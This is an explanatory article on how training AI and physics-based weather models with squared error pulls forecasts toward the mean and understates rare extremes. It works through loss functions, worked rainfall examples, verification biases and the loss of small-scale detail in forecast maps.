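# Why forecasters trained on squared error understate rare extreme outcomes

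## Weather forecasting models and how they are trained

Mean squared error (MSE), a standard measure of error in numerical forecasts, is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Developers of machine-learning models also use it as a training objective, adjusting the model to make the MSE as small as they can. A model trained this way to predict a single value tends towards the average of everything that might happen. Rare and dangerous outcomes usually lie far from that average, so the model's forecasts understate them or miss them entirely.

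Most of the evidence on this effect comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters find out within days whether they were right and can check their forecasts against decades of records. In 2022 the leading global forecasts still came from physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere (numerical weather prediction). As of late 2026, several weather services and at least one large technology company also run AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather to predict future weather.

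### Why a forecast is a distribution

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading global forecasting systems. According to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026), ECMWF makes its analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with an earlier short forecast. These observations have gaps and errors, so many slightly different atmospheric states fit the same analysis.

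The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference today can lead to very different weather several days later. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) gives this as the reason forecasting centres compute a range of outcomes. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks.

Suppose that tonight's analysis shows a shallow area of low pressure over the Atlantic. In one atmosphere that fits the analysis, the low deepens and strikes the coast on Thursday as a violent storm. In another, which differs by a fraction of a degree in a region with few instruments, it stays weak and drifts south. Nothing in the analysis tells the two apart, so no forecaster working from it can, however skilled. What a forecaster can properly give is the set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the predictive distribution. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues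 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write it in roughly this form:

$$p(x_{t+\tau} \mid x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \ldots)$$

Here *x* is the state of the atmosphere, *t* is the time the forecast starts, *Δt* is the interval between recorded states, and *τ* is the lead time, or how far ahead the forecast is made. The bar means "given". The distribution is usually narrow at a lead time of a few hours, and by the second week it is nearly as wide as the normal range of weather for the season.

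A deterministic forecast, also called a point forecast, gives one value for each place and time, with no statement of uncertainty. It therefore reduces the distribution of possible outcomes to a single number, which statisticians call a functional of the distribution. The mean, the median and the 99th percentile are all functionals, and they can differ widely when the distribution is lopsided. In practice, the training objective determines which functional a deterministic model gives.

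### Physics-based forecasts and ensembles

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from the analysis and computes how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change over a short interval. It repeats this until it reaches the desired lead time, producing one forecast per run. For years the standard of comparison was ECMWF's single high-resolution run, HRES, which Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, called the top deterministic operational system in the world. HRES covered the globe on a 0.1° grid (roughly 10 km) and took about an hour to compute a ten-day forecast.

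HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, with sharp fronts and compact storms, rather than an average of many. To represent other possible courses, ECMWF runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes 50 members that start from slightly altered analyses and use slightly altered model physics, plus one unaltered control member, all on a 9 km grid and out to 15 days. Users turn the members into probabilities by counting. If 5 of 50 have gusts above 30 metres per second over a town, the forecast probability is about 10%. With an ensemble of that size, counting cannot distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

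Averaged over many forecasts, the control is more accurate than any single altered member. ECMWF still counts it as equal to the other members, and warns against treating it as the real forecast and the rest as secondary.

ECMWF no longer uses the name HRES. It first made HRES and the ensemble control identical, then removed the duplication in an upgrade on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The data that used to go out as HRES now go out as the ensemble control. Most published comparisons between AI and physics-based models still use the old name, and so do the sections that follow.

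### How an AI weather model learns

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, is a useful example because later systems kept most of its procedure. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state is a grid of about a million points, spaced 0.25° apart (about 28 km at the equator). Each point has 227 numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at different heights, so a state contains about 235 million numbers.

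During training the developers compare the output with what the weather did and reduce the mismatch to a single number, the loss. For a deterministic model it typically looks like this:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(\hat{x}_k - x_k)^2$$

The sum runs over all *K* numbers in the predicted state, where *x̂* is the predicted value, *x* is the true value and *w* is a weight. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters (GraphCast has 36.7 million) to lower *L*, and the process repeats with another date from the archive.

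*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes the error weights used to train ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The weights make most variables contribute about equally, and they count errors in the upper atmosphere less than errors near the ground. Neither adjustment depends on how unusual the weather is, so an error of five degrees counts the same on a mild afternoon as in a deadly heatwave. Squaring makes an error of ten degrees count four times as much as an error of five, but this does not stop the model from understating extremes, for reasons that need a little mathematics.

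To forecast further than six hours, the model takes its own output as the next input, reaching ten days in forty steps. A model trained only on real starting states forecasts poorly from its own slightly wrong ones, so developers add a second phase of training in which the loss covers several consecutive steps. Lam and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 12, or three days, and Moldovan and colleagues did the same for AIFS. Beyond the third day, the model repeats what it learned at shorter range. Running the finished model takes very little compute. AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

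For most of the training, the "true" values in the loss come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining archived observations with a single version of its physics-based model, the one in operation in 2016, to produce a complete global map for every hour. GraphCast was trained on the years 1979 to 2017, and AIFS was trained on 1979 to 2022 and then more briefly on ECMWF's operational analyses.

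AI weather models of this kind therefore still depend on physics-based modelling, despite their name. They train on a physics-based model's estimates of past weather and start each forecast from such a model's estimate of current conditions. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors in the analyses pass into the models, and that surface temperature and precipitation have known biases. The dependence shows whenever ECMWF changes its physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that in tests before the May 2026 upgrade, the new analyses raised the existing AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%, and the team had to train the next version partly on data from the new system.

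### Loss and score

During training, developers adjust the model to reduce a loss. Once the model is finished, they compute a score for its forecasts of weather from years they kept out of the training data, and they do not use that score to adjust the model. Losses and scores are easy to confuse because they often share a formula.

GraphCast was trained and evaluated on nearly the same measure. Its loss was a weighted MSE, and one of its two main scores was the square root of that, the RMSE. The other was the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal conditions. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Physics-based models like HRES aren't fitted to RMSE this directly, so GraphCast's lead could have come from its training on the measure used to score it. To check, the GraphCast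 team smoothed both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the best RMSE, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the combinations. Its advantage in average accuracy was therefore real, although this check still compared the models only on RMSE.

The same forecasts can look different under other scores. Moldovan and colleagues counted rainy days over Europe in 2023 and found that an earlier version of AIFS forecast drizzle far too often and daily totals above 10 mm too rarely. They attribute the missing heavy rain both to over-smooth forecasts and to a coarser grid than the physics-based model's. Clare and colleagues describe the newest deterministic AIFS as partly less smooth than its predecessor and more realistic in its vertical air movements, though these changes did not directly improve its verification scores.

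### Extremes and records

"Extreme" has two meanings in this literature, and each poses a different problem for a model. The first is a value in a high percentile for its place and season. Lam and colleagues counted a temperature as extreme heat if it fell in the top 2% for its location, month and time of day, and repeated the test at 5% and 0.5%. Extremes in this sense are uncommon but well represented in the training data. ERA5 has about 1,200 values for noon in July at a single grid point over 39 years, and about 24 of them are in the top 2%. HRES did better on this test at a lead time of 12 hours, and GraphCast did better at five and ten days. The test was lenient toward models that understate extremes, because it allowed each model's departures from normal to be scaled up before extremes were counted.

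A record-breaking event is a value more extreme than any observed at the same place and in the same month during a fixed reference period. If that period covers the training data, the model has no examples of such a value for that place and month, so it has to extrapolate or rely on data from other places. Record-breaking weather is not always dangerous. The warmest January day on record in a cold town may be pleasant, while July heat well below the record can kill. Different definitions of an extreme can also rank the same models differently, so a claim that AI models forecast extremes well or badly is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

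### The systems in use in late 2026

GraphCast belongs to the first generation of deterministic AI models, along with Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi. These models showed that a neural network could compete with HRES, and much of the published research on AI and extremes is about them. ECMWF ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two others daily alongside its own system until the May 2026 upgrade. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, call them increasingly out of date.

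ECMWF runs two AI systems for the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead. AIFS Single is deterministic, while AIFS ENS is a probabilistic ensemble of 51 forecasts that went into operation in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF moved both to their second version in May 2026. The United States' weather agency, NOAA, also has a single-forecast model, AIGFS, and an ensemble, AIGEFS, which builds on GraphCast. A third NOAA system, HGEFS, pools the AI ensemble with the agency's physics-based one, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. The German and Canadian services have their own AI models, AICON and GEML. Google's current model, WeatherNext 3, is probabilistic, and Google lists 64 members and a new forecast every hour. It has supplied weather information to Search, Maps and the Gemini app since September 2026, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most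 advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS are trained with losses that compare a whole set of forecasts, rather than a single value, with the outcome.

Some weather models are still trained on squared error. Moldovan and colleagues used it to train AIFS Single 1.1, and they note that such models take less compute to train than probabilistic ones, which makes them attractive for trying out new features.

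AIFS performs very well by the usual measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, and that it is substantially better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones but tends to underestimate their strength. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, found that the deterministic version's maximum winds were too weak by almost 29 knots (about 54 km/h) on average over the 2025 season. For storms that strengthened rapidly, which leave people the least time to prepare, the error was around 70 knots. They attribute the weak winds to the deterministic training and to the 0.25° grid, which is too coarse for the core of a cyclone. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model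 that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, also advises caution about weak intensity forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble. That ensemble is not trained on squared error, so squared error is unlikely to be the only cause.

How does training on squared error, which rewards average accuracy, affect forecasts of the rare extremes that matter most? The grid and the training data could each cause a model to understate extremes too, so how much of the shortfall is due to the training objective?

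## Why squared error rewards predicting the average

The effect of the training objective follows from a few lines of algebra that involve no network, grid or archive. Take one uncertain quantity *Y*, such as tomorrow's rainfall in a town, and a forecaster who knows its predictive distribution exactly but has to give a single number *c*. Write *μ* for the mean of the distribution and E for an average over it. The error *c* − *Y* is the sum of *c* − *μ* and *μ* − *Y*, and squaring that sum gives three terms:

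$$\mathrm{E}[(c-Y)^2] = (c-\mu)^2 + 2(c-\mu)\,\mathrm{E}[\mu-Y] + \mathrm{E}[(\mu-Y)^2]$$

The middle term is zero, because outcomes above the mean and outcomes below it cancel on average. The last term is the variance of the outcome, so

$$\mathrm{E}[(c-Y)^2] = (c-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The choice of *c* doesn't affect the variance, so expected squared error is lowest when the other term, (*c* − *μ*)², is zero, at *c* = *μ*. The best single forecast under squared error is therefore the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. A dangerous outcome in the tail changes the forecast only by as much as it changes the mean.

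A weather model has to make a forecast for every starting state. *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024) extends the argument to all of them using the law of iterated expectations, which implies that the average error over all situations equals the average of the errors within each group of situations that look the same to the forecaster. A model flexible enough to treat each group separately therefore minimizes the total error by predicting each group's own mean, called the conditional mean. If two atmospheres fit the same analysis but only one leads to a storm on Thursday, they are in the same group and get the same forecast.

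The loss weights in GraphCast and AIFS do not change this result. A weight on a variable or a height multiplies both terms above by the same constant, so the same prediction still minimizes the loss.

### Other losses and what they produce

Under absolute error, which is the size of the miss without squaring, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast *c* by a millimetre reduces the error by a millimetre if the outcome lies above *c* and increases it by a millimetre if the outcome lies below. Raising *c* therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it.

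The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, charges different prices for the two directions. For a chosen level *α* between 0 and 1,

$$L_\alpha(c,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-c) & \text{if } y \ge c \\ (1-\alpha)\,(c-y) & \text{if } y < c \end{cases}$$

At *α* = 0.99, the loss for a forecast that is too low is 99 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising *c* therefore reduces the expected loss until only 1% of the probability lies above *c*, so the best forecast is the 99th percentile.

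Tilmann Gneiting set out the general theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). He calls a loss consistent for a functional if forecasting that functional gives the lowest expected loss under every predictive distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median and quantile loss for the matching quantile. Gneiting argues that a request for "a forecast" is not meaningful unless it names the functional or the loss, since competent forecasters could answer with very different numbers. Squared error was the default in meteorology. He found that 58 of 63 papers that scored forecasts with a loss function in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error.

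Squared error belongs to a family of losses, the Bregman functions, that all have the mean as their best forecast. Under mild conditions, every loss consistent for the mean belongs to this family. For positive quantities, one member is *y* log(*y*/*c*) − *y* + *c*. Switching to another loss in the family can change how training proceeds but not which forecast is best. Some functionals have no consistent loss, as Gneiting shows for conditional value-at-risk, a measure popular in finance that averages the worst few percent of outcomes.

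Some deterministic weather models are trained on mean absolute error, which rewards predicting the median rather than the mean. Huawei's team trained Pangu-Weather this way, according to *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, notes that the developers chose absolute error because training converged faster, and that most comparable models used squared error. The model in *PuYun* (2024) uses absolute error to learn single steps, then squared error to train over several steps. The choice matters little when a quantity's predictive distribution is roughly symmetric, because the mean and median are then nearly equal. Beucler and colleagues accordingly treat the two losses together, since both give a central value and favour smooth forecasts.

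### A one-in-twenty flood

Suppose tomorrow's rainfall has a 95% chance of being 10 mm and a 5% chance of being 200 mm, and that the town floods above 100 mm. The mean is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 mm. The median is 10 mm and the 99th percentile is 200 mm. Each of the three is the best forecast under its own loss:

| Forecast | Expected squared error (mm²) | Expected absolute error (mm) | Expected 99% quantile loss (mm) |
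|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm (median) | 1,805 | **9.5** | 9.4 |
| 19.5 mm (mean) | **1,715** | 18.1 | 9.0 |
| 200 mm (99th percentile) | 34,295 | 180.5 | **1.8** |

Even a forecaster with enough skill and data to know the exact chance of a flood minimizes expected squared error by forecasting 19.5 mm of rain. That forecast is far below the flood threshold and certainly won't be the amount that falls. Forecasting the flood amount would make the expected squared error 20 times as large.

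Squaring penalises large misses heavily, which raises the forecast from 10 mm to 19.5 mm. But raising the forecast also increases the squared error on the 95% of days when only 10 mm falls. The expected squared error is smallest at the mean, where a 5% chance of being 180.5 mm too low balances a 95% chance of being 9.5 mm too high. If the flood became more likely, the forecast would rise steadily and pass 100 mm once the chance exceeded about 47%. The median would stay at 10 mm until the chance reached 50%, then jump to 200 mm. The 99th percentile would make the same jump at 1%. A quantile loss does not automatically help, because the flood takes up only the top 5% of the distribution and the 90th percentile is therefore still 10 mm.

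An obvious repair is to count errors more heavily on wet days. Gneiting proves what happens if a weight *w*(*y*) depends on the outcome: the best forecast under weighted squared error becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[Y\,w(Y)]}{\mathrm{E}[w(Y)]}$$

This is the mean of a different distribution, in which heavily weighted outcomes are more likely than they are in reality. If each outcome is weighted by its rainfall, the forecast for the town becomes 2,095 / 19.5, or about 107 mm. That is above the flood threshold, but it is also more than five times the average rainfall after such a forecast. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how people use the forecast.

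### How far the forecasts shrink

Real predictive distributions have more than two outcomes, and some weather is easier to predict than other weather. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, use a simple model that brings in predictability directly. The outcome *Y* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It could be the departure of temperature from its seasonal average, in units of its usual spread. The forecast *X* has standard deviation *σ* and correlation *r* with the outcome:

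$$X = \sigma\left(rY + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\varepsilon\right)$$

Here *ε* is random noise with standard deviation 1, unrelated to the outcome. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma r = (\sigma - r)^2 + (1 - r^2)$$

With *r* fixed, the squared error is smallest when *σ* = *r*. To minimize it, a forecaster whose forecasts correlate at 0.6 with the weather should let them vary only 60% as much as the weather does. This gives an error of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for forecasts that vary as much as the weather. At *r* = 0.9 the reduction is small, from 0.20 to 0.19. At *r* = 0 the best forecast is the seasonal average every day, with an error of 1, while an unskilled forecast that varies as much as the weather has an error of 2. Subich and colleagues also apply the formula separately to weather patterns of each size.

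Even a modest loss of spread makes extreme forecasts much rarer. A normally distributed outcome is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. If the forecasts are also normal, with the same mean but *r* times the standard deviation, they exceed that threshold only when a standard normal variable exceeds 2.33/*r*. At *r* = 0.9 this happens about 0.5% of the time, half as often as the event occurs. At *r* = 0.6 it happens about once in 19,000 forecasts, or about twice in a century of daily forecasts, while the event itself would occur about 365 times.

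These figures assume that every day is equally predictable. If some extremes develop from conditions that are easy to recognize, a squared-error forecast will contain more of them than these figures show.

### Two ways to check for bias

The shrunken forecast still passes the most natural test of honesty. Collect all the days on which it gave some value *x*, and the outcomes on those days average *x*:

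$$\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X = x] = x$$

Now sort the same days by what happened instead. With *σ* = *r*, the forecast equals *r*²*Y* plus noise that averages zero, so on days when the outcome was *y* the average forecast was

$$\mathrm{E}[X \mid Y = y] = r^2 y$$

At *r* = 0.6, the average forecast before a heatwave three standard deviations above normal was 1.08 standard deviations above normal. Forecasts of cold extremes also shrink towards normal, so they are too warm. *Adaptive Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter for Improved Estimation of Extremes* (2019) describes how the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy observations, likewise underestimates high extremes and overestimates low ones.

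Both equations describe the same forecast, and much of the disagreement about whether such forecasts are "biased" comes from people using different equations. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, separated the two views formally by splitting the joint distribution of forecasts and observations either into outcomes given forecasts or into forecasts given outcomes. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, applies both views to human forecasters who gave probabilities of aircraft icing near large US cities. Their forecasts 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 52%, and icing occurred 52% of the time. When icing did occur, their forecasts had averaged 59%, far short of 100%. Any forecaster who is unsure and reports that honestly will also average below 100% in those cases.

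Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket. Suppose that each item has a true average rate of sale, that the forecast equals this rate, and that daily sales vary around it by chance. When items are grouped by forecast, their average sales match the predictions. When they are grouped by actual sales, the best sellers look under-forecast, because items that happened to have a lucky day are over-represented among them. Items that sold nothing all look over-forecast, because their forecasts were above zero. These apparent errors come from selecting items by outcome, which partly selects them by luck, and not from any fault in the forecasts.

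It might seem better to demand forecasts that match extremes on average whenever extremes occur. In the Gaussian model at *r* = 0.6, that demand is expensive:

| Standard deviation of the forecasts | Expected squared error | Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | Average outcome when the forecast is 3 | How often the forecasts contain the 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (lowest squared error) | 0.64 | 1.08 | 3.00 | 1 in 19,000 |
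| 1.0 (as variable as the weather) | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1 in 100 |
| 1.67 (matches observed extremes) | 1.78 | 3.00 | 1.08 | 1 in 12 |

The forecasts in the last row reach the right height on extreme days because they exaggerate on every day. They predict the 1% event about eight times too often and have a larger squared error than forecasting normal weather all year would. Statisticians call the problem of rewarding such forecasts the forecaster's dilemma. If people evaluate forecasts only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015).

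The middle row matters most for the comparison with physics-based models, which produce weather of roughly realistic strength. These models also understate the extremes that occurred, but by a factor of *r* instead of the *r*² that squared error produces. An AI model's underestimates of heatwaves that happened are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against squared error, because any imperfect forecast that is not exaggerated will show a shortfall. Squared error makes the shortfall larger and leaves almost no extreme values in the forecasts.

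When the forecast in the example is 19.5 mm, the rain does average 19.5 mm. But a resident who needs a flood warning cannot tell from that number alone that the chance of a flood is one in twenty.

### The same information under four labels

Losses can also mislead when people use them to rank models. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, demonstrate this with a simulation. They draw a "weather state" *W* evenly between 0 and 10, and then an outcome from a lopsided distribution of positive values, the gamma distribution, whose mean and spread both grow with *W*. Four forecasters see *W* and know the distribution. One reports *W* itself, and the others report the mean, the median and the 90th percentile of the outcome. At *W* = 9, those three forecasts are about 18, 16 and 32. The scores over 10,000 draws,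 where lower is better, were:

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** |

Each functional scores best under its own loss. An analyst who saw only the RMSE column would rank the 90th-percentile forecaster last, with an error 64% above the best. Yet all four series rise and fall together, and anyone who knows the rule behind one can compute the others from it. The differences in the table come entirely from which number each forecaster chose to report.

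Gneiting and colleagues then scored the same forecasts against the square of the outcome. The 90th-percentile forecast now had the best score under all three losses, simply because it tends to be the largest. A forecast that is best for one quantity may not be best for another computed from it.

### When the average is good enough

If nothing is uncertain, the predictive distribution is a single value and every functional equals it. In the Gaussian model, this is the case *r* = 1, where the forecast does not shrink toward the average. A squared-error model therefore has no built-in tendency to understate a violent storm it can predict with confidence. It understates events that are uncertain at the time of the forecast, and it understates extremes most because they lie furthest from the average. The effect should then grow with lead time. Pangu-Weather's developers found that their model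 underestimated extreme values more at longer lead times. They also found that ECMWF's physics-based model tended to underestimate them, so the loss cannot explain every underestimate.

Some users need only the mean. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) shows that when the cost of a decision is linear in the uncertain quantity, the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the best choice. For example, a hydropower company might earn a fixed sum for each millimetre of rain on whichever of two valleys it taps. One valley reliably gets 15 mm, and the other has the distribution from the flood example. The company should choose the second because its mean is higher, at 19.5 mm. If it relied on a forecast of the median, it would choose the wrong valley.

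Comparing mean forecasts stops working when the benefit or damage from rain is not linear in the amount. If the company can use at most 50 mm in a day, the risky valley provides an average of only 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12 mm of usable rain, so the steady one is better, although the mean forecasts have not changed. According to *Coherence is not enough* (2026), the mean is sufficient only when the best action depends on nothing else about the distribution. Flood protection depends on more than the mean because damage begins at a threshold.

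Squared error handles skewed outcomes better than its reputation suggests. If the rare outcome in the rain example were 400 mm instead of 200, the mean would rise from 19.5 to 29.5 mm. The median would stay at 10 mm, even if the rare outcome were 4,000 mm. *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* also calls forecasts of the mean unbiased, meaning that over many days their total matches the total rainfall.

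Absolute error can reward a much worse forecast than the mean. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a statistician who knew the true process and forecast its mean with a pessimist who forecast 0.05, almost nothing, every day. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although the statistician had a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. This problem affects Pangu-Weather less because its nine weather variables do not include rain.

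Wind is harder for both losses. Pangu-Weather and most similar models forecast it as two numbers, the eastward and the northward component. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, bringing a 30 m/s wind from the west in one case and from the east in the other. The forecast that minimizes squared error is the mean of each component, which gives a wind speed of zero even though a gale is certain. Under absolute error, every eastward value from −30 to 30 m/s has the same expected error, so that loss doesn't favor forecasting a gale either.

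### How closely trained models follow the algebra

The algebra shows that predicting the mean minimizes squared error, but a trained model may not predict the mean. Bonavita tested this for Pangu-Weather by comparing its forecasts with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a reasonable estimate of the true mean, and found that they differed. In the first 24 hours, the ensemble average kept nearly all the detail in the ERA5 analyses, while Pangu-Weather lost much of the variation in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km. At five days, however, the ensemble average was smoother than Pangu-Weather's forecasts for large weather systems.

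The mismatch at five days probably arises because Pangu-Weather's longest step is 24 hours, so it reaches that range in five steps, and its loss never included an error five days ahead. The average is the optimal forecast for the lead times in the loss, which end at three days for GraphCast and AIFS. The missing detail on the first day needs a different explanation because, judging by the ensemble, most of it was predictable. The network may not have learned to predict it, in which case some of the outcomes it averaged over were ones a better network could have ruled out.

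## How uncertainty about place and timing becomes smoothing

Forecasters are often more certain that a storm will form than they are about where it will be at a given hour. A model trained on squared error averages over the possible positions, just as it averages over possible amounts of rain. On a map, that average looks like a broad, weak storm.

### The double penalty

Imagine a map with only two cells, A and B, and a storm of size 1 that is certain to hit one of them, with equal chances. The table gives the squared error summed over both cells:

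| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm in A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half a storm in each cell | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| No storm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong grid cell is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it hit and once for the false alarm where it didn't, which meteorologists call the double penalty. When the storm is equally likely to hit either of two cells, forecasting half the storm's intensity in each gives the lowest expected squared error, even though that weather never occurs.

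More possible positions make the problem worse. With four equally likely cells, the expected error is 1.5 for a full storm in one cell, 0.75 for a quarter of a storm in each, and 1 for no storm at all. A physics-based model that predicts a realistic storm slightly out of place can therefore score worse than a forecast with no storm. Subich and colleagues point out that this has long made physics-based models hard to evaluate, especially when a finer grid gives them more small features to misplace. The penalty matters more in training, because developers adjust the model to reduce it, which teaches the model to weaken its storms.

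Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) note in *PhysMetrics.Weather* that absolute error also has a double penalty. In the four-cell example, it favours forecasting no storm, which has an expected absolute error of 1, compared with 1.5 for either of the other forecasts.

Uncertain timing has the same effect. If a storm moves at 50 km/h and may run two hours early or late, its position at any given moment is uncertain by 100 km in each direction.

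### A map as a sum of waves

Subich and colleagues split a map into waves of different lengths, much as a sound can be split into tones, to find out which parts of the map lose the most strength. On a sphere, these waves are called spherical harmonics. The wavenumber *k* is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by *k*. Low wavenumbers describe the broad pattern of highs and lows, and high wavenumbers describe fronts and the cores of storms.

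Each wave has a coefficient, a complex number that records its strength and position. Let *α* stand for the coefficients of the forecast and *β* for those of the actual weather. Several waves with different orientations, numbered by *l*, share each wavenumber. The power at wavenumber *k* is the sum of their squared strengths, written here as *a*² for the forecast and *b*² for the weather:

$$a_k^2 = \sum_l |\alpha_{k,l}|^2, \qquad b_k^2 = \sum_l |\beta_{k,l}|^2$$

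The coherence *C* measures how well the two sets of waves line up:

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_l \mathrm{Re}\left(\alpha_{k,l}\,\beta_{k,l}^*\right)}{a_k\,b_k}$$

Here Re takes the real part and the star marks the complex conjugate. Coherence works like a correlation at one scale. It is 1 if the forecast has the right pattern at that scale, even if the pattern is too weak or too strong, and 0 if its pattern is unrelated to the actual one.

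Each scale contributes separately to the squared error of the whole map:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sum_k \left(a_k^2 + b_k^2 - 2\,a_k b_k C_k\right)$$

For a single scale this is the formula for one uncertain quantity from the previous section, with coherence in place of correlation. The error is smallest when

$$a_k = C_k\, b_k$$

A model with a coherence of 0.95 for waves 3,000 km long should therefore predict them at 95% of their real amplitude. If its coherence is 0.3 for waves 300 km long, it should predict them at 30% of their real amplitude, which leaves 9% of their power. The resulting map has nearly correct large-scale weather and very little fine detail.

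### Why small features fade first

An error in position matters more for a short wave than for a long one. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give the squared error for a wave of amplitude *A* and wavelength *L* that a forecast places a distance *d* from its true position:

$$A^2\left[1 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{L}\right)\right]$$

Misplacing a wave by 50 km produces a squared error about 1,300 times as large for a 200 km wave as for an 8,000 km wave of the same amplitude. Leaving the wave out produces an error of *A*²/2. Garg and colleagues say that omitting the wave is better once the uncertainty in its position exceeds about half a wavelength, but their formula puts the threshold at a shift of one-sixth of a wavelength. A wave misplaced by half a wavelength has four times the error of an omitted one.

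A model can also weaken a wave without removing it. Suppose the position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation *s*. The average over all possible positions is then the original wave multiplied by exp(−2π²*s*²/*L*²). With *s* = 100 km, the waves that minimize squared error are:

| Wavelength | Share of amplitude kept | Share of power kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 95% | 91% |
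| 1,000 km | 82% | 67% |
| 500 km | 45% | 21% |
| 250 km | 4% | 0.2% |

The same averaging lowers the peaks of storms in the forecast. Suppose a bell-shaped area of rain has an intensity that falls to about 60% of its peak 50 km from the centre. If its position is uncertain by 100 km both east-west and north-south, the average map shows a peak only one-fifth as high as the real one. A rain area ten times as wide would keep 96% of its peak.

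Small features also become unpredictable sooner, because errors grow faster at small scales. Garg and colleagues compared ten AI models with ERA5 on 30 starting dates, using the pressure pattern about 5 km above the ground. After one day, most of the models had close to the right amount of power at nearly all scales. By day 5, the models trained on squared or absolute error had lost half the power at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 they had lost half at about 1,300 km. Three models with probabilistic training kept their fine detail, and one of them, NVIDIA's Atlas, had too much. The ten models also differ in design, size and training data, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the loss function is responsible.

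Subich and colleagues tracked the smoothing during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast. They examined temperature waves about 400 km long, roughly 1.5 km above the ground. After a brief adjustment from random output, the strength of the predicted waves closely followed their coherence, as the formula requires. The network first smoothed these waves heavily, then restored part of their strength as it learned to predict them.

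The relevant coherence is therefore what the network has reached so far, which may be lower than the atmosphere allows. This is consistent with the earlier explanation of why Pangu-Weather loses predictable detail on the first day.

### Effective resolution

GraphCast's grid points are about 28 km apart, but its five-day forecasts contain much less detail than that spacing suggests. A model's effective resolution is the shortest wavelength at which it still produces realistic variation. Physics-based models also have an effective resolution coarser than their grid, because they damp small waves to keep the calculation stable and because they only approximate processes such as turbulence.

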